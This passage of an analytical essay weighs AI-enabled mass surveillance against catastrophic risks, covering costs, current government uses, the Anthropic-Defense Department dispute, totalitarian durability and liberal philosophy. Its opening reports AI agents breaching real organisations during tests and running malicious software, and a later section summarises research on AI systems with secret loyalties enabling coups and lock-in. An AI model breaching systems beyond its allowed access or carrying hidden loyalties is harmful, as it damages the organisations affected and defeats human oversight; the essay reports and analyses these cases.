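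The same month, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured tests. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). Incidents like these made Anthropic less certain about the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' own misbehaviour, so it later raised its estimate of that risk from "very low" to "low".

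These breaches were far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. But they do not fit preventive policing as he describes it, in which officers look for a person preparing an attack. A freedom officer watching OpenAI's staff would have seen engineers running a test. The formula also counts people, but a developer can run thousands of copies of an agent at once.

Software is easier to monitor than people in some ways, because whoever runs it can record every command. This danger is therefore a reason to monitor AI systems, and perhaps to limit access to the chips they need, but not to put cameras in homes. Monitoring AI systems could still intrude on their users, unless reviewers can check for danger without reading private conversations.

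Recording everything also doesn't guarantee that somebody will notice an attack. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

### From the Stasi to automatic listening

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, provide a baseline for how many people mass surveillance used to require. In 1989 they had about 91,000 full-time staff and 189,000 informers in a country of 16.4 million, or one employee for every 180 people and one informer for every 87. Monitoring the whole world at those ratios would take about 46 million secret police and 95 million informers.

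Much of this labour went into listening, reading and writing reports, which AI can now do. A program can transcribe a conversation, translate it, summarise it and compare it with earlier ones. In the earlier example of a country of 300 million people, 6,250 officers could check the 300,000 alarms that software raised in a day. That is one officer for every 48,000 people. The Stasi employed about 270 times as many per head. The country would need other staff too, but not the nearly 3.5 million informers it would have at the Stasi's ratio.

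### The cost of monitoring everyone

Bostrom suggests that if the High-tech Panopticon cost about US$140 per person a year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He gives the price as an example, not as an estimate of the real cost.

Even the percentage may be wrong, depending on how one measures GDP. At $140 per person, covering the 2019 world population of about 7.7 billion would have cost about $1.08 trillion. That was 1.2 per cent of world GDP at market exchange rates (about $88 trillion) but 0.8 per cent at purchasing-power parity (about $135 trillion), which adjusts for lower prices in poorer countries. Market exchange rates are better for cameras and chips, which countries buy at world prices, and purchasing-power parity is better for the wages of local officers. Output has since grown, so $140 for each of today's 8.3 billion people would come to slightly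 under 1 per cent at market exchange rates too.

Poor countries would find the system harder to afford. In a country that produces less than $1,000 per person a year, $140 per person would be more than 14 per cent of output. Richer countries would probably have to finance the system there, since one unmonitored country could leave everyone exposed.

AI has made it very cheap to process what people say. In 2007 the psychologist Matthias Mehl and his colleagues found that the students they recorded spoke about 16,000 words a day. That is roughly 21,000 tokens, the word fragments developers use to measure and price text, or 7.7 million tokens a year. In 2025 developers charged around $0.10 to process a million tokens with a small model and around $5 with one of the strongest. At those prices, processing a transcript of everything one student said in a year would cost about $0.77 with the small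 model and $39 with the strong one.

| Price per million tokens | Cost per person a year | Cost for 8.3 billion people |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.77 | $6.4 billion |
| $1 | $7.70 | $64 billion |
| $5 | $38 | $320 billion |

Even the most expensive option would cost about a quarter of 1 per cent of world GDP. A government could spend much less if a small model read everything and passed only the suspicious passages to a better one.

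But this is only the price of reading a transcript. The omitted costs could be much larger:

- **Transcription.** At 150 words a minute, 16,000 words take 107 minutes. OpenAI launched its Whisper transcription service in 2023 at $0.006 a minute, which would come to about $230 per person a year. A government that ran free software on its own computers would probably pay far less.
- **Video.** Suppose that a model examines one image a second for 16 waking hours and that each image takes 250 tokens. That makes about 5.3 billion tokens a year, which would cost about $525 even at the lowest price in the table. One image every ten seconds would cost about $53 but could miss what someone's hands were doing.
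- **Storage.** A basic video stream of one megabit per second would fill about 2.6 terabytes per person a year, unless the government deleted it quickly.
- **Sensors.** If a tag cost $100 and lasted three years, it would add $33 a year, before the cost of mobile data and repairs.
- **Human review.** If each officer in the example above cost $60,000 a year, checking the alarms would cost less than $2 per resident, even with extra staff for weekends. With ten times as many false alarms, it would cost ten times as much.

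Bostrom's $140 is therefore plausible for a system that monitors audio continuously and video occasionally, but too low for one that closely monitors what everyone does with their hands, at least at these commercial prices. This matters because the physical Panopticon was supposed to catch plotters who work alone and say nothing. AI has made it cheap to monitor speech and writing, which is more useful for finding dissidents than for finding someone who uses a fermenter and tells nobody.

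### AI surveillance in 2025 and 2026

Governments are already using AI for more limited surveillance. London's Metropolitan Police reported that in the year to September 2025 its live facial recognition cameras scanned more than three million faces and led to 962 arrests. It recorded only ten false alerts, eight of them for Black people. One false alert per 300,000 faces is far lower than the 0.1 per cent error rate in the earlier example. But the task was easier, because the system compared faces with a list of people the police were already looking for, so it would not have detected a plotter whom nobody suspected.

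Axios reported in March 2025 that the US State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students, looking for apparent supporters of Hamas. The Guardian reported the same month that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was training a language model on intercepted Palestinian conversations. In September, Microsoft cut off some of the unit's cloud services after the Guardian reported that the unit was using them to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on a huge scale.

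Autocracies use the technology as well. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that Iran was using drones and facial recognition to enforce its rules on women's headscarves. In October 2025 OpenAI said it had banned accounts, apparently linked to Chinese government bodies, whose users had asked ChatGPT to help design surveillance tools. One user asked for a proposal for a system that would compare travel bookings with police records to warn of "high-risk" Uyghurs.

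None of these systems comes close to monitoring a whole population all the time. But the Iranian, Chinese and American examples concern dress, ethnicity and opinions, which the argument from mass destruction gives no reason to police.

### Anthropic and the Defense Department

In 2026 Anthropic and the US Defense Department were in dispute over whether an AI company may refuse to let its own government use its products for mass surveillance. The department began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 and six months later demanded that the company allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop all its restrictions except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The department held that private suppliers should not decide how it uses technology it has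 bought, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Defense Department then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had previously kept for foreign adversaries. It issued two designations under different laws, and the courts have split over them. In California, Judge Rita Lin struck down one on 27 August. She found that the government had wanted to punish the company for criticising it, and wrote that invoking national security "is not a blank check" (quoted in MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*). A federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on 25 September by two votes to one (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*,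 2026). The majority accepted that the company's restrictions could compromise military operations.

The second designation remains in force. Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told CNBC on 20 November that the company was still "definitely" a risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

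Neither ruling shows that the department planned to spy on Americans, but "all lawful uses" could permit extensive surveillance. American agencies can buy location records and other personal data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine this data into detailed accounts of millions of people's lives.

A company's refusal is also a weak safeguard, because the government can turn to another supplier or the company can change its mind. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed the California ruling but argued that Congress should set the limits. In an article republished by Homeland Security News Wire as *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, he objected to leaving people's privacy to closed-door negotiations between the military and an AI company. His objection seems right, though the refusal did bring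 the question to public attention.

### Does the same progress help both sides?

AI strengthens the case for surveillance to the extent that it lets more people make weapons of mass destruction. But it also makes surveillance cheaper, which strengthens the case against it, because the high cost used to protect people from their governments. The Stasi depended on about 280,000 staff and informers, any of whom could refuse an order, do the job badly or warn a friend. A government that relied on software would need far fewer people to cooperate.

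Better hacking also makes a central surveillance system more dangerous to own. Blackmailers and foreign spies would target its recordings of everybody's private life, and an attacker who got inside could disable the system before releasing a pathogen. If AI agents can break into AI companies by accident, a government should not assume it can keep determined attackers out.

So far, the evidence that AI makes surveillance cheaper is stronger than the evidence that it lets beginners cause mass death. A government can already use software to read millions of messages, but someone who gets a plan for a pathogen from a chatbot still has to make it work in a laboratory. Better models could change this quickly, especially if they are combined with automated laboratories that do the practical work.

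Bostrom's argument for building the surveillance system before any threat appears assumes that construction would take many years. Most adults already carry a phone with a camera and a microphone, so a government with suitable software might be able to set up a crude version in months. That weakens the case for building it in advance, although it also makes it easier for a government to build one when there is no such threat. But AI could also shorten the warning by helping someone turn a published discovery into a weapon within days, and then even a few months would be too long to set up the system.

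## Whether ubiquitous surveillance is the greater catastrophic risk

The objection to ubiquitous surveillance is that it might allow a tyranny that never ends, which could be worse than the attacks the system was meant to prevent. To prevent mass murder, the police would have to notice someone who works alone and tells nobody. A system that could do this could also catch every dissident, because dissidents have to persuade other people and so are easier to notice. A tyrant who took over the system could therefore use it to prevent the strikes, conspiracies and uprisings that might otherwise remove him.

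Surveillance that is too unreliable to protect the public could still protect a ruler. If the police arrested nine out of ten people who were each preparing a pandemic, the tenth could still start one. If they arrested the same share of a resistance movement, the remaining members would probably be too few and too frightened to achieve much.

How much it would add to a ruler's security depends on what has ended tyrannies in the past, and often it was not dissidents.

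### How totalitarian governments ended

In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Caplan (2008) asks whether the totalitarian governments of the twentieth century were bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky. He means governments that tried to remake human nature through terror, above all those of Hitler, Stalin and Mao. Such governments killed more than 100 million civilians. He notes that ordinary dictatorships, which have more modest aims, have been quite durable.

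Hitler fell only because he lost a war. He faced no serious opposition at home, and his generals wanted a less aggressive foreign policy, so Caplan thinks he could have ruled for life if he had been more cautious. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their successors relaxed the terror. Khrushchev released most of the Soviet Union's slave labourers, and Deng Xiaoping let Chinese peasants farm more or less privately. In 1985 the Soviet leadership chose Mikhail Gorbachev, whose moderate reforms grew beyond his control.

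Caplan argues that these systems changed because their new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth, not because the systems had stopped working. Communist rule was very secure while Stalin and Mao were starving millions of people, and conditions were comparatively good when the reforms began.

He thinks they lost faith largely because free countries existed. Senior officials were the most likely to travel, and they could see that foreigners were richer and happier. A regime can keep its future leaders from learning this by closing its borders, as North Korea has done, but it then falls behind its rivals until one of them can overthrow it at little risk. A totalitarian state could avoid both problems only if there were no free countries left.

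Caplan admits that he has few cases, and counts the collapse of the whole Soviet bloc as basically one case. East Germany fits his account fairly well. The Stasi watched the population more closely than almost any other secret police, but the regime fell within months in 1989, after Gorbachev made clear that Soviet troops would not rescue it.

### What surveillance would change

Caplan therefore thinks that better surveillance would make it easier to root out dissent but is unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer, which is awkward for critics of surveillance. After Stalin, the Soviet Union kept its people in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. The real threat to the regime was the official who hid his doubts until he reached the top, and Caplan thinks surveillance would do little to expose him. He worries more about brain scans or genetic tests that could keep sceptics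 out of the ruling party, drugs that could make people docile, and medicine that could keep a dictator alive indefinitely. *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, lists surveillance among the things that Caplan believes could make totalitarianism far more stable, which overstates his claim.

But he may have underrated it. The night before Gorbachev became leader, he told his wife that they could not go on living like this. By his own account, they were walking in the garden because they avoided serious conversation indoors in case of hidden microphones. A freedom tag would have recorded him, and a hard-line rival with access to the recording could have ended his career. But the tags could stop a secret reformer from rising among the leaders only if the leaders wore them too.

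Caplan considers world government the most dangerous political development because it could remove both the foreign armies that might overthrow a tyranny and the free countries that might discredit it. Bostrom suggested that a democratic world government might protect against a totalitarian one better than the present order does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably begin as a democracy, but if it later became totalitarian, no free countries would be left outside it.

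The objection is therefore much stronger against surveillance combined with global governance than against surveillance alone. A surveillance state with free neighbours would still have most of the Soviet Union's weaknesses. But Bostrom's general protection requires both surveillance and global governance, and global governance could remove those weaknesses.

Caplan estimates the probability that a totalitarian world government will emerge within the next 1,000 years and last for at least 1,000 years.

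| Condition | Caplan's probability |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| The number of independent countries does not fall | 0.1% |
| The number of countries falls to one | 25% |
| Genetic screening for personality becomes cheap and accurate, and parents decide how to use it | 3% |
| The same screening exists under extensive government regulation | 10% |

These figures imply that he gives a single world state at most a 20 per cent chance of emerging, since a higher chance would by itself push the total risk above 5 per cent. He calls the estimates guesswork and offers them mainly to make disagreements clearer. They don't show that unifying the world would raise the risk to 25 per cent, because the number of countries might fall to one after a totalitarian power had already conquered the others.

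He was not very alarmed either. In a 2008 post on Econlib, he wrote that of all the dangers in the book containing his chapter, only nuclear war gave him pause. That is consistent with his estimate of 5 per cent over 1,000 years, which is only about half a per cent per century. *Stable totalitarianism*, an overview of the problem, also describes the outcome as fairly unlikely, because a regime would first have to dominate much of the world and then entrench itself.

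### Rulers who need nobody's help

Even a dictator needs soldiers and officials to carry out orders, and sometimes they refuse. In August 1991 hard-line Soviet leaders tried to remove Gorbachev, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

AI could remove this check. In *AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report from the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to him personally. A developer could build a secret loyalty into systems that the government later relies on. Or a few people could keep the best AI for themselves and use it to plan a coup and hack their opponents. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar mainly discuss seizing a single country, but they think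 similar methods could let someone take over the world.

A High-tech Panopticon would be valuable to such a group. A group that had secretly made the system's software loyal to itself could see what the army, the courts and the opposition were planning, and hide its own preparations from the freedom officers. Bostrom's human supervisors would be some protection, but the more work the software did, the fewer people would be in a position to notice the hidden loyalty.

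No government can yet replace its army and police with software, so even a ruler with excellent surveillance still depends on people who might turn against him, although surveillance would help him identify them.

Taking power is also easier than keeping it for centuries. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman consider how long a regime could last. They assume there is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Lock-in occurs when an important feature of the long-term future, which could have turned out in many ways, becomes more or less settled. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that an institution run by AGI could pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions.

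The institution would first have to preserve its goals. Later generations distort a human founder's wishes as they reinterpret them, but an institution could store an AI that understood the founder's goals, keep copies in many places, and correct copying errors automatically. Second, it would need staff who stayed loyal. If experience gradually changed the values of its AI staff, it could have a fresh copy of the original judge each difficult case, or let many copies vote. Finally, it would have to protect itself. If it already dominated the world's economy and armies, it could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else, and watch any possible rivals cheaply.

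This would deal with the problems that Caplan identified, because the ruler's machine successors would have no doubts and there would be no foreign rivals. The surveillance might not have to cover everything. According to the paper, it might be enough to stop other people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival institution of similar strength, or escaping to settle other parts of space. Bostrom wants surveillance for the first of these purposes.

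The argument shows at most that lock-in would be feasible. Finnveden and his colleagues say little about whether anyone would want it, and they make two large assumptions. The first is that developers could reliably make AI pursue the goals they intended, which nobody yet knows how to do. The second is that most of the world's economic and military powers had agreed to set up the institution, or that it already dominated them. Holden Karnofsky had also argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he called his own discussion of lock-in "pretty hand-wavy". The later report by Finnveden and his colleagues is much more detailed, but it is still reasoning about machines that don't exist.

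The methods that could lock in a tyranny could also preserve democracy or a ban on certain weapons, and the authors think some stability may be essential for liberal democracy to survive in the long run. Refusing to build a surveillance system now would also give only limited protection against lock-in, because a regime with enough loyal AI could build its own.

### Turnkey totalitarianism

Even a surveillance system that a government built in advance and left mostly switched off would risk turnkey totalitarianism. Bostrom quotes an objection from the civil-liberties writer Julian Sanchez, who imagines compulsory cameras in every home that the police may activate only with a warrant. The police might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove, and people could eventually gain control of them and use them against the public out of panic, malice or misplaced confidence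 in their own judgment.

A small risk from each government can add up. Suppose a country changes its government every four years, and each new one has a 1 per cent chance of using the surveillance system to impose totalitarian rule. Over a century, the chance that at least one does so is about 22 per cent. The risk may also rise in an emergency, when a government can most easily justify using the full system.

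Bostrom thinks technical safeguards might help, for example by requiring several independent bodies to agree before the system could operate. He also has two replies that would apply even if the safeguards were imperfect.

His first reply is again that a careful project in calm times might pre-empt a worse one in a crisis. He also thinks societies might drift into nearly complete surveillance without any crisis, because collecting data is convenient, until one small further step would produce the Panopticon.

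Recent American history gives this reply mixed support. In 1978, after Senate investigators had exposed years of illegal spying on Americans, Congress passed the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which set up a special court to approve surveillance. This was the sort of careful arrangement Bostrom has in mind, though on a much smaller scale. Within weeks of the attacks of September 2001, President Bush secretly authorised the NSA to collect telephone records and some international communications without the court's approval. The crisis produced a hurried surveillance programme, as Bostrom fears, but the careful arrangement already in place did not prevent it. The Act did give later governments a system of oversight to return to. The programmes eventually came under the court's supervision, and Congress ended the bulk collection of telephone records in 2015.

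His second reply is that some added risk of totalitarianism may be worth accepting for protection from Type-1 technologies. Caplan agrees that a small chance of totalitarianism is the lesser evil if humanity is really doomed without decisive action, but he doubts that people can recognise such a situation. Totalitarian movements have always claimed that some grave danger required great sacrifices, and few of the problems turned out to be as intolerable as they had seemed. He fears that exaggerated doomsday worries could lead to world government, and through it to totalitarianism.

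*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* is less favourable to surveillance. It argues that even if someone had invented a pathogen that could kill billions, surveillance would be good only if the authorities used it to stop the pandemic and did not do more harm with it afterwards. It holds that neither condition is very likely to be met under any familiar form of government. This seems too pessimistic about the first condition, because a government would have strong reason to stop a plague that could kill its own leaders. The second is harder to meet, since the government would still have the surveillance system after the danger had passed.

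### Could repression create the attackers?

The Ye Wenjie effect would connect the two dangers, because repression would create some of the attackers. In Ćirković's account, some people adopt a regime's contempt for human life, as in the Spanish fascist slogan "Long live death!", while others suffer under the regime and come to hate humanity. A surveillance state could then use the attackers it had created to justify still more surveillance.

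The effect is plausible, but even the novel contains a counterexample. Ye Wenjie's main collaborator is an American billionaire who turned against humanity because of radical environmentalism, not totalitarianism. The real cases don't support the hypothesis either. Aum Shinrikyo arose in democratic Japan, Andreas Lubitz was a citizen of democratic Germany, and whoever sent the anthrax letters mailed them in the United States. But three cases prove little, and a totalitarian government might catch would-be mass murderers early or keep their attacks secret.

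The evidence on ordinary terrorism is better. In 2006 the economist Alberto Abadie compared countries' political freedom with ratings of their terrorism risk. He found the greatest risk in countries with an intermediate level of freedom, and less in both very free and highly authoritarian ones. If this pattern applied to a single country over time, a free society that drifted towards authoritarian rule would face more terrorism risk before it faced less. But Abadie compared countries at one time, so he could not show that lost freedom caused the terrorism. Most terrorists also don't want to destroy civilization, so the pattern may not hold for those who do.

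More hopefully, Ćirković suspects that people who turned to violence because they opposed totalitarianism may still have a sense of right and wrong, which would make them easier to deradicalise.

### A break-even comparison

An invented example shows what someone would have to believe for surveillance to be worth its risks. Suppose that over a century it would cut the chance of a catastrophe from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and raise the chance of lasting totalitarianism by two percentage points. If C is the harm of the catastrophe and T the harm of the totalitarianism, surveillance prevents an expected harm of 0.04 × C and causes an expected harm of 0.02 × T. The two are equal when

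T = 2 × C

Surveillance therefore does more harm than good if lasting totalitarianism would be more than twice as bad as the catastrophe. The break-even point moves when the probabilities change:

| Change to the example | Catastrophe risk removed | Totalitarianism risk added | Surveillance loses if T is more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 points | 2 points | 2 × C |
| Repression doubles the number of attackers | 3 points | 2 points | 1.5 × C |
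| The system cuts the risk of catastrophe only by half | 2.5 points | 2 points | 1.25 × C |
| A world government runs the system | 4 points | 10 points | 0.4 × C |

The second row assumes that the police keep missing the same share of attackers, so the remaining risk of 1 per cent doubles. Repression would have to multiply the number of attackers by five to cancel the whole benefit. The ten points in the last row are invented too. Caplan's estimates can't go straight into the table because they cover 1,000 years instead of a century.

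**Permanence.** Suppose the catastrophe only just meets Bostrom's threshold and kills 1.2 billion people, each of whom would otherwise have lived another 40 years. In total, 48 billion years of life would be lost. If totalitarianism made each year of life 10 per cent less valuable for 8.3 billion people, the loss would be equivalent to 830 million years of life every year. The regime would do as much harm as the catastrophe after about 58 years, and twice as much, which is the break-even point, after about 116. Surveillance would then be worth its risks if such regimes usually fell within a century, but not if they lasted for several centuries. If life under the regime were 30 per cent less valuable, the break-even point would come after only 39 years.

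**Extinction.** The calculation changes if some of the catastrophes would have killed everyone, because extinction also eliminates all later generations. Let e be the share of prevented catastrophes that would have been extinctions, p the share of the additional totalitarian regimes that would be permanent, and f the fraction of the future's value that a permanent regime would destroy. If only the long-term future counts, and people eventually recover from any other catastrophe or regime, surveillance breaks even when 4 × e = 2 × p × f, or

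e = p × f / 2

If one regime in ten would be permanent and destroy half the value of the future, surveillance is worthwhile as long as more than 2.5 per cent of the catastrophes it prevents would have caused extinction. If every regime would be permanent, the threshold rises to 25 per cent. Kallenborn and Ackerman thought terrorists extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term, so the share of attacks with today's technology that would cause extinction may be below even 2.5 per cent.

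Permanent totalitarianism would be worse than extinction only if life under it were worse than no life at all, which would make f greater than one. Caplan suggests that an eternity of totalitarianism might be that bad. If lives under it were as bad as ordinary lives are good, f would be two. In that case, if every totalitarian regime were permanent, surveillance could at best prevent as much harm as it caused, and only if every catastrophe it prevented would have been an extinction.

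If a later government would build an identical system anyway, the decision to build one now matters less, but the break-even ratio stays the same. The verdict changes if the later system would be worse. To put Bostrom's first reply in numbers, suppose that a system built in a crisis would remove only three points of catastrophe risk and add six points of totalitarianism risk. If the chance of such a crisis is more than one in three, not building the careful system adds more totalitarianism risk on average than the two points the careful system would add, so building it reduces both dangers.

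The case for building a careful surveillance system in advance depends on the system keeping its safeguards. If a government would remove them in a crisis, the system would add two points of risk in calm times and six in a crisis. With an even chance of a crisis, that averages four points, compared with three if nobody had built anything in advance.

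## What liberal political philosophy says about giving up privacy for protection

Ubiquitous surveillance would do harm even if no tyrant took it over, because everyone would lose most of their privacy. Liberals, in the broad sense of people who think a government must justify any limit on its citizens' freedom, disagree about whether a real danger of mass death could justify that loss.

### What privacy protects

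The philosopher James Rachels argued in 1975 that people need some control over who knows what about them to have different kinds of relationships. A patient tells her doctor things she would never tell her employer, and confiding in each other is part of what makes people friends. Two friends wearing Bostrom's freedom tags could still confide in each other, but they could not keep what they said between themselves. The blurring in Bostrom's scenario would protect their modesty more than the privacy of their conversation.

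People also need privacy to think for themselves. They try out ideas they would be embarrassed to defend in public, and drop most of them. Bostrom himself worries that people who believe everything is on the record might become "more guarded and blandly conventional". There is some evidence for this. In 2016 the legal scholar Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects had fallen sharply after Snowden's revelations, although reading them is legal. We can't tell from page views whether those readers changed their opinions or just looked elsewhere.

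Political opposition often depends on privacy too. In 1958 the US Supreme Court ruled that the NAACP, the main black civil rights organisation, could refuse Alabama's demand for its membership list, because members had lost their jobs and received threats when their names came out. In 1964 the FBI, which had bugged Martin Luther King's hotel rooms, sent him a recording with an anonymous letter that seemed to urge him to kill himself. So even people with nothing to hide have a reason to want privacy for others, because they may benefit from the movements those others organise.

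The King case also shows how knowledge gives one person power over another. An official who knows a politician's secrets has a hold over her even if he never mentions them.

One reply is that software would do nearly all the watching. The American judge Richard Posner argued in 2005 that a computer sifting through data doesn't invade anyone's privacy, because it isn't sentient, and that it keeps people from seeing most of the data. This addresses the worry about embarrassment well but the worry about political opposition poorly, because a government can set the same software to look for political organisers instead of plotters.

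### A test case

Suppose there is a credible one-in-a-thousand chance each year that somebody will release a pathogen that kills a billion people, slightly below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The chance of at least one such pandemic in a century would be about 9.5 per cent. Deaths would average a million a year, slightly fewer than on the world's roads, and any one person would have about a one-in-8,300 chance of dying this way in a given year. Suppose also, for the moment, that making everybody wear a freedom tag would remove nine-tenths of the danger, and that no milder measure would do as well.

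### Safety as the condition of liberty

Thomas Hobbes, who wrote *Leviathan* (1651) during the English civil wars, thought that people without a common power would live in constant fear of violent death. They would therefore agree to obey a sovereign who could protect them. The sovereign would decide what peace required, including which opinions people could teach, and subjects would owe obedience only as long as he could protect them. Hobbes was not a liberal, but many liberals have adopted his idea that government rests on a contract people make for their own safety.

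In *How Terrorism Upsets Liberty*, the political theorist Tamar Meisels applies this reasoning to terrorism. She argues that if people enter the social contract for security, and nobody can be free without personal safety, then there is no balance to strike between liberty and security. She still thinks some restrictions of civil liberties would be acceptable and others would not.

Waldron (2009), in *Security as a Basic Right (After 9/11)*, considers the related possibility that nobody can enjoy any rights without security. He draws on the philosopher Henry Shue, who called a right basic if people need it to enjoy all their other rights. Shue counted physical security as basic, but he also counted some liberties, including freedom of movement and a say in how institutions are run. A government that took away those liberties for the sake of safety would be sacrificing one basic right to protect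 another.

The contract argument shows why people need a state, but it doesn't show that they must accept every measure that would make them slightly safer. People in Hobbes's state of nature can't farm or trade because somebody may kill them at any time, whereas people who face a one-in-8,300 annual risk can do both.

Hobbes would leave that decision to the sovereign, so in the test case the tags would be legitimate if the ruler thought them necessary. John Locke found this absurd and compared it to guarding against polecats and foxes while thinking it safe to be eaten by lions. Anyone who fears other people enough to want a sovereign should also fear what the sovereign could do to them.

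### What could justify a limit on liberty

In *On Liberty* (1859) John Stuart Mill held that society may use force against a person only "to prevent harm to others". This principle allows force to stop someone from releasing a pathogen, and Mill thought officials could step in before a crime when they saw someone preparing to commit one. But he warned that governments are far more likely to abuse their power to prevent crimes than their power to punish them, because almost anything people do could make some crime easier. For example, a bioterrorist could make use of a biology course, a rented shed or a locked door.

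Mill's example was the sale of poison. If people bought it only to commit murder, the state could ban it, but they also buy it for innocent reasons. He proposed that sellers record the buyer's name and address, the date, the type and amount of poison, and the stated purpose. This would leave evidence against a murderer without preventing innocent people from buying poison. It is a form of surveillance, but it covers only purchases of dangerous goods.

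A defender of the tags could find some support in Mill, who thought the state could make people testify in court and bear their fair share of the common defence. Wearing a tag might count as a form of military service, though one that, unlike conscription, would never end. Mill also said that a risk of harm to others is necessary to justify interference but not always enough. In the test case, his principle would permit the tags without settling whether they were worth imposing.

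John Rawls set a stricter condition in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He gave basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience, speech and assembly, priority over economic gains, so a government may limit them only for the sake of liberty itself. A pandemic that killed a billion people would take away all of its victims' liberties and might destroy the public order on which everyone else's liberties depend, so preventing it could be the right kind of reason. Bostrom suggests that the Panopticon might pay for itself by cutting the cost of police, courts and prisons, but Rawls would not let a government count those savings as a reason to limit basic liberties.

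Rawls also thought a government could limit freedom of conscience to protect public order only if its fears rested on evidence and reasoning that everyone could accept. The word "credible" therefore matters a great deal in the test case. Nobody has observed a thousand years of modern biotechnology, so the estimate would have to come from models and expert judgment. If the experts disagreed by a factor of a hundred, or if officials kept the evidence secret, citizens would have no shared basis for giving up their liberties.

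Robert Nozick, who had the strongest view of individual rights, treated them in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) as limits on what anyone may do to a person, however good the results. But in a footnote he left open whether people may violate rights to avoid "catastrophic moral horror". A billion deaths would surely qualify, but it is much less clear that a one-in-a-thousand chance of that many deaths would.

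If the exception depends on expected deaths, it is hard to limit. Traffic kills more people each year than the test case would on average, so the same exception could justify filming every driver at all times. If the exception applies only when the horror is nearly certain, the test case falls far outside it. A billion deaths at once are plausibly worse than the same number spread over a thousand years, because society might not recover, but then the exception is about the survival of civilization rather than the number of deaths.

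Nozick also thought that a public that restrains people because of what they might do should at least compensate them. If everyone wore a tag, everyone would get protection in return, which might be enough compensation for most people but not for a dissident whose life the tag had ruined.

Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu are much more willing to give up privacy. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012) they argue that it has always been easier to do great harm than great good. Almost any driver could kill several people today by driving into a crowd, but few could save as many. Technology increases the harm that one person can do, while human morality, which evolved in small groups, has not kept up. They conclude that claims to privacy weaken as great harm becomes easier to do, and that liberal democracies may need more surveillance. They don't expect surveillance to be enough, so they also favor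 research into improving people's moral motivation, possibly including drugs or genetic changes.

They would probably accept the tags in the test case. But their argument also applies to the officials who run the system. The officials' ancestors evolved in small groups, like everyone else's, and a database of everyone's private lives makes it very easy for a few officials to do great harm. If these facts weaken citizens' claim to privacy, they should also weaken the officials' claim to hold such power.

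### The trade-off thesis

Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule defend a more economic view in *Terror in the Balance* (2007). According to their trade-off thesis, liberty and security are both good, and a well-run government will already have taken every measure that increases one without reducing the other. It can then increase security only by reducing liberty. When the danger grows, the best balance shifts toward security. Posner and Vermeule see no reason to think that governments strike this balance worse in emergencies than at other times. They want judges to defer to the executive in emergencies because judges know less and act more slowly.

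In the test case, such a calculation might start with the average of 900,000 deaths a year that the tags would prevent. If each victim would otherwise have lived another 40 years, that saves 36 million years of life annually, or about 1.6 days for each of the world's 8.3 billion people. On this measure, the tags are worthwhile if wearing one reduces the value of a year by less than 1.6 days of life, or about 0.43 per cent. If the annual chance of the pandemic were one in a hundred, the limit would be 16 days.

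Many people would probably give up 1.6 days of life a year to avoid being filmed for the other 363. The calculation leaves out grief, social collapse and later generations, which favor the tags, and the risk of tyranny, which counts against them. But it does show that even a horrifying danger may not clearly justify constant monitoring.

It also assumes that the government has no way left to make people safer without reducing their liberty, but real governments often do. Under the American telephone records programme, citizens gave up some privacy and got almost no additional security. A government in that position faces no trade-off and should drop the programme.

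Jeremy Waldron's article "Security and Liberty: The Image of Balance" (2003) raises several other objections. He points out that defenders of rights have usually denied that a government may reduce those rights whenever the benefits to others increase. He doubts that losing liberty always makes people safer, because governments sometimes want to be seen doing something. He adds that a government with more power to prevent attacks also has more power to harm its own citizens. He also asks who loses liberty and who gains safety. After the attacks of September 2001, most Americans lost very little liberty, while Muslim immigrants lost a great deal.

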